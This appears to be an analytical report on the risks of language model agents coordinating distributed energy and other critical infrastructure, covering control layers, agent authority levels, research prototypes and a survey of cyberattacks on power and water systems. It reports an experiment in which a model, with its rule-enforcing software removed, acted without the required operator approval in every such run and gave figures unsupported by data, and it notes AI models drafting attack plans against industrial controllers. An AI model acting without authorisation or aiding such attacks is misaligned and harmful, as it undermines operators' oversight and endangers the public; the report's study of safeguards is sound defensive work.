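# Risks of language model agents coordinating distributed energy and other critical infrastructure

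## How is distributed energy controlled, and what would language model agents do?

Distributed energy resources (DERs) are small generators, batteries and controllable loads connected near consumers, such as rooftop solar panels, home batteries and car chargers. Software increasingly runs them in large groups, as if each group were one power station, and researchers are building language model agents to plan and coordinate that work. A language model agent is a large language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a grid simulator or a price feed, and acting on the results. How much authority such an agent should have depends on what the equipment does, how fast it does it and who can intervene, so this section first describes how DERs are controlled now.

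### How a grid stays in balance

The wires of an alternating-current grid store almost no energy, so generators must produce, at every moment, what consumers use plus what the lines lose as heat. The grid's frequency, normally 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America, shows whether supply matches demand. When demand exceeds supply, the heavy rotors in power stations make up the difference with energy from their rotation, so they slow down and the frequency drops. When supply exceeds demand, the rotors speed up and the frequency rises. Frequency is practically the same across an interconnected grid, so the failure of a power station in Spain can be detected in Poland.

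Voltage varies along a power line, falling where consumers draw power and rising where someone feeds it in. Utilities try to keep it within roughly five percent of its nominal value. They do this with transformers, capacitor banks and reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that delivers no net energy but raises or lowers voltage. Each line also has a thermal limit, the load above which it overheats.

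Operators built this system around a few hundred large power stations, each with its own staff, and power flowed one way, towards the consumer. Rooftop solar upsets several assumptions behind that design. At noon, power can flow backwards out of a street and push up the local voltage. At sunset, the panels stop generating just as people come home and use more power. The operator often cannot see the panels, only demand that is lower than expected. Panels and batteries also have no heavy rotor, so as they displace power stations, the grid's frequency changes faster after a disturbance.

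The same devices are also a remedy, because a battery or a car charger can change its output faster than most power stations can. The International Energy Agency projects that demand response, in which consumers shift or cut their use on request, must reach 500 gigawatts by 2030, ten times the 2020 level. *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and Kranzl, 2025) cites agency figures that place about 60% of the potential in buildings and home car charging. Reaching the 2030 level means sending coordinated orders to millions of devices that consumers own.

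### One command, and the measurements on their way back

Suppose the system operator, which balances a region's transmission grid, expects to be 50 megawatts short at seven on a hot evening. It buys the missing power in its market or calls on a contract. The distribution utility, which runs the local wires, checks whether those in the affected streets can carry the extra flow, and may cap how much power one neighbourhood exports.

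The order then goes to an aggregator, a company that controls many DERs together and sells their combined flexibility. If its customers' batteries deliver 5 kilowatts each, it needs ten thousand of them. It picks batteries that have enough charge and whose owners haven't opted out for the evening. Often it can't reach the batteries directly, so it sends its list to the vendor cloud, the manufacturer's servers, which every device stays connected to over the internet. The cloud sends each house a setting, for instance to discharge at 5 kilowatts until nine. The setting reaches the inverter, the device that converts direct current from a panel or battery to grid power and carries out control settings. The inverter checks the setting against its own limits and the voltage at the house, then ramps up.

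Real arrangements differ from this chain. In some markets, the aggregator deals directly with the system operator, and the distribution utility learns of the order late. Some manufacturers are also aggregators. Other designs have no central controller and use consensus control, in which neighbouring devices exchange values until the values converge.

Measurements travel the other way. The inverter reports its voltage, output and state of charge to the vendor cloud, the aggregator adds up the reports, and the operator receives a total. The utility also has its own sensors in substations. Their readings reach the control room through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system operators use to monitor and command remote equipment. SCADA and the devices under it are operational technology (OT), meaning computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. A calculation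 called state estimation then combines the imperfect measurements into a single best estimate of voltages and power flows.

No person or device in this chain has information about all of it. The operator who asked for 50 megawatts sees only the total, not the individual batteries, and the inverter has data about its own street but not about the shortage. An agent could run in the house, at the aggregator or in the control room, and its location determines what it can control and whose measurements it has to rely on.

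### Which decisions leave time for an agent

Control happens in layers, and each has its own clock.

| Layer | Typical time | What acts | Room for an agent that needs seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Milliseconds, up to about a tenth of a second | Relays and circuit breakers that cut off a fault | None |
| Inverter self-regulation | A fraction of a second to several seconds | The inverter's own program, responding to local voltage and frequency | None in the loop itself |
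| Dispatch | Minutes, often in five-minute steps | System operators and aggregators, with optimisation software | Yes, with time left for a check |
| Planning | Hours to days | Engineers who schedule generators, maintenance and charging | Ample |

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) timed six language models as they repaired faults in simulated networks. The fastest took just under 6 seconds on average to reach a solution and the larger ones took more than 16, even though the Google models' reasoning was set to a minimum to save time. A relay and breaker clear a typical fault in about five cycles, and a North American grid goes through 360 cycles in 6 seconds. Newer models may well answer faster, but relays and inverters already follow simple fixed rules, and it is hard to see what a language model would add. In a five-minute dispatch interval, by contrast, even a 16-second answer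 leaves more than four minutes for a person to review it.

The fast layers follow settings that people choose in advance, such as the voltage at which an inverter reduces its output or the current at which a relay trips. An agent that is too slow to run the fast control loops itself, but has permission to change these settings, would still determine how the equipment responds within milliseconds when a disturbance occurs hours later.

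### Three levels of authority

What matters most about an agent in this setting is what stands between its output and the equipment. Three levels cover the cases.

An agent *advises* when its output goes only to a person. It may summarise alarms or recommend a switching plan, and the person carries out any resulting action in the usual way.

An agent *proposes* an action when it puts the action into a form that a machine can execute, but a person or a safety gate must approve the action before it runs. A safety gate is a check outside the agent that allows or blocks proposed actions.

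An agent *acts alone* when its output reaches the equipment and nothing outside the agent has to agree first.

The level applies to an action rather than to a whole product, so one agent can read measurements freely, need approval to start a simulation and have no access to a circuit breaker. The levels describe only formal authority. An operator who accepts every recommendation because there is no time to examine it has given the agent more authority in practice than it has formally. Requiring approval also does little good if the approver sees only the agent's own account of the situation.

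### What researchers have built

Grid-Agent goes furthest towards control. Its task is to remove *violations*, which occur when a voltage is outside its permitted range, a line is above its thermal limit, or part of the network is cut off from supply. It can do this by opening or closing switches, placing and running batteries, or curtailing load, which means cutting some consumers' demand.

Five agents divide the work. A topology agent reads the network and lists the violations. A planner, the core language model, writes a sequence of actions. It is instructed to try switching first, then batteries, and to cut load last. An executor applies the plan to a copy of the network by calling a power-flow solver, a program that computes the resulting voltages and flows. A validator then recomputes the state of the copy. It accepts the plan if the plan has solved the problem without creating new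 ones. If the plan has made no progress, the validator restores the earlier state and the planner tries again. A summariser writes the explanation.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three standard networks of up to 69 nodes, with as many as 29 simultaneous violations. Four of the six models resolved every scenario, while the two smallest resolved 63% and 44%. The best models removed nearly three violations per action, often because one well-chosen switch relieved a whole branch.

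These are good results on small problems. Zhang and colleagues compare language models with one another and leave a benchmark against conventional optimal power flow software to future work, so nobody can yet tell whether the agent beats the tool engineers already have. Placing a battery in a real grid also takes months, not seconds. The solver computes a steady state, and *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that power-flow results alone cannot establish whether a grid stays stable after a disturbance. A plan can therefore pass this validation and still be unsafe to carry out. Grid-Agent acts alone, since no person approves its plans and the validator is part of the same system, but only in simulation. Zhang and colleagues call the work an exploration, not a finished product.

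*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, describes a similar loop. Its GridDebugAgent diagnoses a failing network model, tries a repair and checks the result, repeating this for up to 50 rounds. It also works on a simulated network.

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) gives the most carefully specified design for transmission control rooms. Its digital twin, a computer model used to predict how an action would affect the real grid, represents the Greek transmission network with 35 nodes and 46 lines. When an operator types a question, the language model may respond only with a structured request for one of nine listed tools or with a final reply. A separate layer of ordinary software checks that the tool is on the list, that its arguments are valid, and that the agent is within its step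 limit, which is five by default. Three of the tools run only after the operator confirms the request. For each of these requests, the software layer issues a single-use token that is valid for five minutes and only for that tool and those arguments.

The layer also controls the numbers in the answer. The model receives results as labelled facts and cites them by label, and the layer fills in the value, unit and time. The model therefore cannot put a made-up figure in the answer.

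Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 tasks three times on each of four openly available models, 1,416 runs in all, and their rules held in every one. In a longer series with the smallest model, the agent chose the right tool in 96.5% of the runs that called for one and completed 93.7% of all tasks. When they removed the software layer that enforced the rules, the same model went ahead without authorisation in all 45 runs that should have waited for approval. This is not very surprising, because nothing else was there to make the model wait, but it shows that the restraint had come entirely from the software around it. Without the layer, the backend data also supported the numbers in only 39.2% of the model's answers. The layer's checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, which is negligible compared with the model's own processing time.

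The stakes in this experiment were low, however. Of the three tools that need approval, one starts a simulation of a line outage and the other two start forecasts. None of the nine tools switches anything in the real network, so the agent only advises on the grid.

Most other control-room projects also advise operators. eGridGPT, from the US national laboratory NLR (formerly NREL), combines a language model with simulations to give operators recommendations. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) describes the workload eGridGPT is meant to reduce, such as floods of 1,000 alarms an hour and studies of 1,000 outage scenarios in half an hour. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a power industry research body, is developing aLLarMa, which according to EPRI (2026) lets staff ask questions about alarms and operating data in plain language. Argonne National Laboratory describes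 its GridMind as a reasoning partner for operators. Mylonas and colleagues compared seven such systems and found none whose publication describes mandatory human approval before execution, though they add that this does not prove the systems lack it.

Home energy agents are a different case, because here the research aims openly at agents that act alone. El Makroum and colleagues let a user write an ordinary sentence about the laundry, the dishes and the car. An orchestrating agent fetches the next day's Austrian electricity prices, looks in the user's calendar for a departure time and passes each appliance to a specialist agent. The day has 96 slots of 15 minutes. A washing cycle fills eight of them, so starting in slot *s* costs in proportion to

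p(s) + p(s+1) + … + p(s+7),

where p is the price in each slot. A tool computes this sum for all 89 possible starts, and the agent picks the cheapest that meets the deadline. The dishwasher needs six slots and the car six hours.

The arithmetic is trivial and the tool does most of it, so the experiment tests whether a language model can coordinate three such jobs without a script. Llama-3.3-70B did so in every scenario and matched the optimum computed by a conventional solver. Qwen-3-32B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B scheduled any single appliance perfectly but struggled to coordinate all three. Success with single appliances therefore did not reliably predict success with all three, and the largest model was not the most reliable. The appliances were simulated, and the output was a file of their on and off states.

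One system that El Makroum and colleagues cite did run in a real building. Sawada and colleagues used an agent to control heating and cooling in working offices, and reported energy savings of about 48% and a comfort gain of 26%. The description mentions no approval step, so the agent apparently acted alone on physical equipment, though the potential harm was presumably limited to uncomfortable offices.

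### What operators and utilities have confirmed

The clearest case of language model agents at work in a grid operator is the California ISO, which runs most of that state's grid. In a July 2025 memorandum, *CEO report* (Mainzer, 2025), its chief executive told the board about an AI pilot for outage management. Owners of power stations and lines must ask before they take equipment out of service, and someone has to check that the remaining grid can cope. According to Latitude Media, the operator and its supplier, OATI, tested each agent separately, including one that picks out keywords in outage requests, before joining them together.

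By the summer of 2026, the California ISO had agents in production to help review requests for generator and transmission outages. The figures here come from a conference talk by the operator, as reported in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, a manager at the agents' supplier. The operator's western coordination area receives more than 500 new requests for generator outages and 200 for transmission outages a day, and reviewing them takes analysts around 40 hours of work. Each night, the agents check more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes and flag anomalies. One agent answers questions about procedures with citations, and another monitors critical outages. The agents advise the reviewers, who see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision.

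The eight minutes can't be compared directly with the 40 hours, because people still do the reviewing. More important, Khuhro gives speeds but no error rates. When an audience member asked how to tell whether a model had missed a critical event, the panel recommended comparing its results with those of classical methods and using people as a second line of defence, but gave no figure.

Other confirmed uses are less directly involved in controlling the grid. Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* collects statements from utilities and regulators in New York and South Carolina, and Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* covers connecting new power plants. RTO Insider's news listing *artificial intelligence (AI)* includes an announcement by MISO, which operates the grid in much of the central United States. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine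 Learning* (2025), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, covers machine learning in general, not language model agents.

| Organisation | Use | Status | Authority | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con Edison | Customer service, early signs of equipment trouble, inspection, mapping | In use | Advises, as far as described | Utility Dive |
| National Grid | Finding spare capacity for large new customers | In use | Advises planners | Utility Dive |
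| New York Power Authority | Analysing drone data on vegetation near lines | In use | Advises | Utility Dive |
| Santee Cooper | Load and financial forecasts; unnamed multi-step processes | Being introduced | Undisclosed for the agents | Utility Dive |
| PJM and Duke Energy | Parts of the process for connecting new plants | In use | Planning only, no control | Canary Media |
| MISO | Planning and market operation, with Microsoft | Announced | Undisclosed | RTO Insider |
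| ERCOT | Forecasts and real-time recommendations | Described in its own paper | Advises | ERCOT |

The finance chief of Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, said in September 2026 that the utility will use agents to carry out multi-step processes autonomously, while accountability and risk management stay with people. The utility declined to say which processes, but the context was forecasting and finance, so they may not involve the grid.

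Utilities are negotiating a related question of authority with data centres, where software can change a large load. Emerald AI, whose software slows or shifts computing work in data centres, relays utilities' requests to reduce power. In a British test, it cut the load of an AI installation by more than a third in under a minute. The two sides agree in advance on the largest reduction, the notice and the duration, and the data centre sets floors that no request may breach. People therefore approve a class of actions beforehand instead of each one. The chief operating officer of Silicon Valley Power, a Californian utility, told Utility Dive that the utility must also have complete control of the circuit breaker on the customer's side, and that this was non-negotiable. The account does not indicate that a language model makes these decisions, but anyone who wants an agent to dispatch batteries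 should expect the same demand.

None of these organisations reports a language model agent that sends commands to grid equipment on its own, but this is limited evidence that no such agent exists. In September 2026, New York's utility regulator ordered an inventory of all AI uses because their actual extent "remains unclear". *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. If the expert is right, some utilities may not be sure which level of authority their own systems have.

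### What advocates expect to gain

The case for agents is mainly that they could help operators focus their attention. Khuhro's panel argued that operators face more data and more unfamiliar situations, often with less experience than their predecessors had, and that an agent can pick out what matters now. In homes, the argument is that agents would save residents effort. El Makroum and colleagues cite a projection that home energy management systems must grow from 4 million in 2020 to 32.7 million by 2030, and they blame slow adoption partly on interfaces that make people translate their habits into technical parameters. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Amazon Web Services (2026) includes a control-room "co-operator" and an agent for flexibility events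 among its proposed uses.

Measured gains for the grid itself are scarcer. *Can Large Language Model Agents Balance Energy Systems?* (2025) reports one for unit commitment (deciding ahead of time which generators to switch on) when wind is uncertain. In simulation, the conventional method, which plans against many wind scenarios at once, cost $99.05 million and left 3.04 gigawatt-hours of demand unserved. With a language model agent assisting, the cost fell to $98.87 million, a saving of under 0.2%, and unserved demand fell to 2.32 gigawatt-hours, a cut of nearly 24%. The cut in unserved demand would matter a good deal if it held up on a real grid, but the test systems were small to medium-sized. Unit commitment is also a planning problem, so an agent has hours to answer and engineers have hours to check the answer.

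Saman Zonouz, who studies the security of power systems, says in Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) that some AI systems may come to modify grid operations. He argues that the grid must then be able to keep running safely when one of them fails or is compromised by an attacker. Meng and colleagues, who work at the research institute of China Southern Power Grid, one of the world's largest utilities, are more cautious. Although they are writing about agents that assist with research, they hold that agents should not make grid-operating decisions independently. They would give an agent more autonomy only where people can review the evidence and control what its tools do.

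## What have attacks on power and water systems shown?

The best-documented blackouts caused by hackers all happened in Ukraine. Attacks elsewhere have mostly not cut off the power or water supply, but have stopped operators from monitoring or controlling equipment, or made a device unusable. Losing both monitoring and control would affect a language model agent more than a person, because the agent can work only through measurements and commands, while a technician can drive to the pumping station and turn a valve.

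### Three attacks that cut power in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, intruders reached the control systems of three regional power distribution companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the main official account, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, reports that the three attacks came within 30 minutes of each other and that several people operated the breakers themselves instead of leaving the work to a program.

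The intruders also erased control-room computers, which left the companies unable to monitor their grid, and made communication devices in the substations unusable by corrupting their software. The American investigators concluded that the intruders did this, and interfered with backup power, to slow the repair. According to CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, the intruders also blocked the telephone line that customers would have used to report the outage.

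Crews restored the substations by going there and working by hand. This took a few hours for around 27 substations, according to eWeek's summary of an analysis published by the power industry's information-sharing centre. The automation took far longer to recover, and all three companies were still running under constraints two months after the attack.

The American team based its account on interviews with staff at six organisations and could not review the technical evidence independently, though many separate accounts agreed. Confidence that Russia was responsible has grown since. Ukrainian officials blamed Russian security services shortly after the attack, according to a joint analysis by SANS and E-ISAC. In October 2020, the US Justice Department charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over this attack and the one that followed, but no court has tried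 the case. In July 2021, CISA updated its alert to attribute the attack to the Russian state.

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, another attack shut down a transmission substation near Kyiv, and the city lost about a fifth of the power it was using at that hour. This time a program sent the commands to the breakers. Staff of Ukrenergo, the transmission operator, switched to manual control and fully restored power in a little over an hour.

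Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos argued in 2019 that, besides causing the short blackout, the attackers tried to disable protective relays so that crews restoring power by hand would reconnect unprotected equipment. That part failed and no such damage occurred, so Slowik inferred the aim from the malware. If he is right, attackers were already planning in 2016 to exploit the manual restoration that operators fall back on.

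Two further attacks followed in 2022. In April, Ukraine's computer emergency team and the security company ESET announced that they had stopped an attack on a power company's high-voltage substations. MIT Technology Review reported on an earlier official document that described nine substations as having briefly gone offline, but Ukrainian officials called that document preliminary. On 10 October, intruders used an operator's own SCADA system to open breakers while Russian missiles were striking power stations and lines across the country. Mandiant, Google's security company, described this outage a year later and attributed it to Sandworm, a GRU hacking unit. Mandiant did not disclose where the outage happened, how many customers it affected, how long it lasted or how power was restored, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the intrusion from that of the missiles.

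### Losing sight of the equipment

Equipment can keep running after its operators lose remote contact with it. On 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite network run by the American company Viasat. The German turbine manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines, with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept generating because each has its own controller, but faults became harder to fix because technicians could no longer reset the machines remotely. By 19 April, Enercon had reconnected about 95% of them, partly by replacing modems and partly by using mobile networks. That May, the European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia and described the attack as part of the invasion, so the turbines were probably affected only because they shared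 a network with the intended target.

A smaller outage of the same type occurred in the American West on 5 March 2019. A company that ran wind and solar sites repeatedly lost contact with them over about ten hours, for less than five minutes each time. Generation continued, contact returned by itself after each interruption, and nobody has publicly identified an attacker.

In May 2023, attackers entered the networks of 22 Danish energy companies, according to SektorCERT, the security centre run by Denmark's critical-infrastructure sectors. Several companies disconnected from the internet and kept running without it. At least one could no longer monitor its remote sites and sent staff to operate them by hand. Customers noticed nothing. SektorCERT saw signs that Sandworm was behind part of the activity but said it could not be certain. The security company Forescout later argued that the second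 wave of attacks was part of a mass campaign against companies worldwide and did not specifically target Denmark.

A display that looks normal while the plant is in trouble is more dangerous than no display at all, because an operator who loses the display at least knows that something is wrong. CISA warned on 22 July 2026 that Iranian hackers had altered the programs of industrial controllers in a way that let systems become unsafe "without notifying operators of the anomalies" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An agent that reads the same display as the operator adds no protection in this situation. It would need another source of information, such as a separate sensor or someone at the site.

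### Losing command

The best-known American water case may not have been an attack. On 5 February 2021, an operator at the treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the cursor move on its own and raise the setting for sodium hydroxide, which is caustic in high doses, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The operator put it back, and no dangerous water left the plant. The county sheriff announced a hack, but two years later the former city manager, who had been in office at the time, called it a non-event and suggested that an employee had caused it by mistake. The FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. Oldsmar is therefore not a proven attack, but it does show a person catching a wrong command within moments, whoever sent it.

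The evidence for other attacks is firmer. On 25 November 2023, attackers disabled a controller at a booster station of the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. An alarm sounded, staff switched to manual operation, and the water supply continued. CISA and its partners later counted at least 75 devices compromised in the same campaign worldwide, 34 of them in the American water sector. The attackers called themselves CyberAv3ngers, and US officials place the group under the cyber command of Iran's Revolutionary Guard (Greig, 2026, *US offers $10 million for info on Iranian allegedly behind cyberattacks*).

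In January 2024, intruders made a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, overflow for more than half an hour before the town disconnected the system and ran it by hand. A group that presented itself as Russian volunteers posted a video of the intrusion. Mandiant linked the group to Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, but it is unclear how closely the GRU directed the group.

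On 7 April 2025, someone opened a valve at a dam near Bremanger in western Norway and released about 500 litres a second for four hours, until staff noticed and stopped the flow. The water did no damage. In August, the head of Norway's domestic security service blamed pro-Russian hackers. That October, Canada's cyber agency reported that someone had changed pressure settings at a water facility, which degraded service to the community. The agency did not name the town or a culprit.

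### Losing the use of a device

In November 2024, solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and several other countries and displayed a message that their use was not allowed there. No hacker was involved. Deye, which was in a commercial dispute with Sol-Ark, a seller of inverters in the American market, described the block as an automatic check for devices outside their authorised region. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the inverters had been disabled from China, but it could not determine how many had stopped working or whether the shutdown had affected any grid. Public accounts don't make clear how most owners got their systems running again.

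This may be the most instructive case for distributed energy. The manufacturer could switch off devices in several countries through the connection it normally uses to maintain them. An attacker who took over that connection, a government that pressured the manufacturer, or an agent with permission to send settings to the whole fleet could reach the same devices.

A cyberattack shut down a small British power plant for four days in July 2026. The Telegraph, which broke the story, attributed the attack to hackers close to the Iranian regime, and The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (2026) repeats that attribution. The government has confirmed the incident but has not blamed anyone. The plant is apparently a peaker, a generator that runs for a few hours a week when supply is short. The energy minister said "Nobody lost power", according to Envirotec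 (2026). No one has explained what the attackers gained access to, whether they damaged anything or how the staff restarted the plant. A former adviser to British intelligence told Zorz (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, that four days could count as a quick recovery, depending on the scale of the attack.

Attackers may be starting to target more critical equipment. In *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, Geller (2026) reported on 4 December that the security company Palo Alto Networks had found a new CyberAv3ngers campaign against water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. The company says the group has moved from defacing monitoring computers to sabotaging computers that serve safety processes. So far this is one company's finding. Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, remains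 the best-known case of physical destruction by a cyberattack. The attack on Poland's energy sector in December 2025 also disabled equipment.

### Losing the supply of water

Attacks on water systems have cut off customers too, usually for a short time and in a small area. In December 2023, about 180 homes in Erris, on Ireland's west coast, had no water for two days after attackers hacked a controller of the same make as the one in Aliquippa. A year later, an attacker changed the pump pressure at a waterworks near Køge in Denmark. Pipes burst, and some households had no water for hours. In December 2025, Danish military intelligence attributed the attack to a pro-Russian group with ties to the Russian state.

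The American attacks of July 2026 were much wider. They struck programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves. The most useful official account, FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), reports that utilities in at least seven states had told the FBI since 27 July that they had lost the ability to monitor equipment and in some cases to control it. Some had lost water pressure, and some had flooding. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. CISA (2026) reported that attackers had locked operators out of their controllers, which led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

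Effects varied from town to town. In Braham, Minnesota, workers noticed that the well feeding the water tower was malfunctioning. They isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Meanwhile, residents used water from the tower, which usually holds enough for two days, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. Plymouth, also in Minnesota, found tampered controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. It ran those sites by hand until it had cleaned them up, without interrupting the water supply.

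The worst reported case was in Clayton County, Georgia, where pressure fell and the water authority told nearly 300,000 customers to boil their water, according to Straight Arrow's *12 states, 100 towns*. Service returned within hours, Jones (2026) reports in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, while affected utilities in New Jersey switched to manual operation without disruption.

Most signs point to Iran, but American officials have published little evidence that outsiders can check. The notice from the FBI and the EPA, the US environmental agency, does not identify the attackers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026) reports that US intelligence agencies blame the Revolutionary Guard, but at the end of August TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* still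 described the attribution as uncertain. The sanctions Washington announced that month do not settle the question, because they targeted hackers from Iran's intelligence ministry, a separate organisation, for other intrusions (Greig 2026, *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack*).

### How often did manual operation limit the harm?

The table sorts the cases by the most serious loss in each. It leaves out Oldsmar, and also cases where officials have disclosed too little to place them.

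| Most serious loss | Case | Did staff limit the harm by hand? |
|---|---|---|
| Supply to customers | Ukraine, December 2015 | Yes |
| Supply to customers | Ukraine, December 2016 | Yes |
| Supply to customers | Ukraine, October 2022 | Unclear |
| Supply to customers | Erris, Ireland, 2023 | Unclear |
| Supply to customers | Køge, Denmark, 2024 | Unclear |
| Supply to customers | US water systems, July 2026 | Yes, at many utilities |
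| Use of a device | Deye inverters, 2024 | Unclear |
| Use of a device | British generator, 2026 | Unclear |
| Command | Aliquippa, 2023 | Yes |
| Command | Muleshoe, 2024 | Yes |
| Command | Bremanger dam, Norway, 2025 | Unclear |
| Sight | US wind and solar sites, 2019 | No need |
| Sight | German wind turbines, 2022 | No need, except for repairs |
| Sight | Danish energy companies, 2023 | Yes |

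Manual work helped in six of the fourteen cases, and in two the equipment kept running on its own. The real share of cases where manual work helped could be higher, since the six unclear cases are mostly the ones with the least public information. It could also be lower, if utilities that coped well are more willing to talk about it. More directly, the FBI and EPA list the ability to switch to manual operation among the factors that determined how badly the July attacks hurt each utility. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, an analysis from a Washington research institute, also praises Minnesota and other states for how quickly they turned to manual overrides.

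Manual operation is less effective at preventing outages in a power grid than in a water system. Braham had a full water tower, so its staff could repair the plant before anyone lost water. A grid stores almost no electricity, so crews in Ukraine could end the blackouts by operating it manually but couldn't prevent them.

No public account of these attacks involves a language model agent, and none of the confirmed uses of agents at grid operators replaces a field crew. Over time, though, a utility that trusts an agent to monitor its sites may keep fewer people who know them, and the remaining staff would get less practice. The FBI and EPA ask utilities to maintain and rehearse manual operation, which a utility can't do if it has let the necessary people go.

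An agent could not take the operators' place either. It reaches a pump through the same controller as the operator, so an attacker who locks the operator out also locks out the agent. If the attacker leaves the connection open and the agent has standing permission to give commands, it may make matters worse by acting on false information. After the Ukrainian attack, CISA advised that emergency plans should assume the control system is actively working against safe operation. For an agent, that would mean rehearsing both how to run the system with the agent switched off and how to stop the agent while it is giving wrong orders.

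Manual fallback is harder with distributed energy because there are many more sites. Plymouth had 16 sites to staff, and the Ukrainian companies had a few dozen substations, but an aggregator with ten thousand home batteries could not send a technician to each of them in an evening, with or without an agent. The fallback has to be in the device, as it was in the German turbines, which kept working safely after they lost contact. However, a device that obeys its manufacturer's remote block, as in the Deye case, has no independent fallback against the manufacturer.

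Agents could also help defend these systems. The FBI and EPA mention an organisation that discovered altered controller programs after noticing discrepancies across several sites. Comparing hundreds of controllers with their approved programs is dull work that people put off, and an agent could do it with read access alone. This would give the utility an extra check without reducing its manual capacity.

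### What the public record leaves out

Many incidents never become public. In June 2026 the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that it had dealt with more than 200 attacks on critical infrastructure in a year, but the centre does not routinely acknowledge individual ones. The generator's shutdown became public only a month later, through a newspaper. A government source told the Telegraph that the site was well below the size at which operators must report an attack, "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity". Nearly every DER is smaller than that generator, so someone could disturb thousands of them without any site having to report it.

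Intrusions that do no visible harm are the hardest to count. In late 2022, Microsoft detected that hackers had entered a water system in Guam, and US intelligence agencies concluded that China had directed them. Nothing failed, so nobody would otherwise have had a reason to look. The number of outages is therefore a poor measure of how many systems attackers could disrupt.

Even for well-known attacks, the counts depend on definitions that vary between sources. CISA, as quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*, counted over 100 internet-exposed "systems" that attackers had targeted in July 2026. Greig reports that the attackers breached more than 100 entities, which is a stronger claim. The state-by-state table in Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026), which draws on CSIS, lists 36 attacks in Minnesota,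 nine in Michigan, three in Georgia, two in New Jersey and one in Alabama. One utility can own many controllers, and a targeted controller need not have failed, so these figures may all be correct but measure different things.

Several accounts also have a single origin. SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* notes that the other British newspapers largely relied on the Telegraph. For the October 2022 attack in Ukraine and the newest Iranian campaign, the public depends on companies that sell protection against such attacks. These companies can still be right, and they often have evidence that nobody else holds, but they decide what to publish. Competent teams can also disagree about the same traffic, as SektorCERT and Forescout did over whether anyone had singled out Denmark.

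The hackers are also unreliable witnesses, since groups that want attention exaggerate what they have reached. Governments have their own reasons to blame an enemy publicly or keep quiet, and CSIS notes that a proper technical attribution often takes weeks or months. The physical effects are usually more certain than the culprit. They also matter more in deciding how much authority to give an agent, because a lockout or a false display does the same harm whoever caused it. Any rate of attacks per utility or per year derived from these cases would be a guess.

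### Attackers' use of AI

By 2026 there was good evidence that attackers use AI against infrastructure, but less evidence that it has changed what they achieve. On 19 August, NSA (2026) and other US agencies announced that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers in sectors that included energy and water. Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* adds that this activity was mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destruction. In Mexico, intruders used commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a campaign that reached the office systems of a water utility serving the Monterrey region, according to a Dragos analysis summarised in WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*. Experts interviewed for Axios' *AI is supercharging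 hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) said that AI mainly reduces the time and expertise attackers need to exploit existing weaknesses. In a test by the security company Frenos, reported in Sabin's *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (2026), three of the ten models produced successful attack plans against industrial systems in roughly 90% of attempts, while the strongest American open-weight model did so in 5.2%. Frenos did not name the models, and the test covered planning, not attacks on working plants.

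## What happened in the attack on Poland's energy sector in December 2025?

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers damaged control equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The same day they attacked a manufacturer and two combined heat and power plants, which generate electricity and pipe the leftover heat to homes. Nobody lost power or heating. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* calls the incident the first major coordinated attack on distributed energy.

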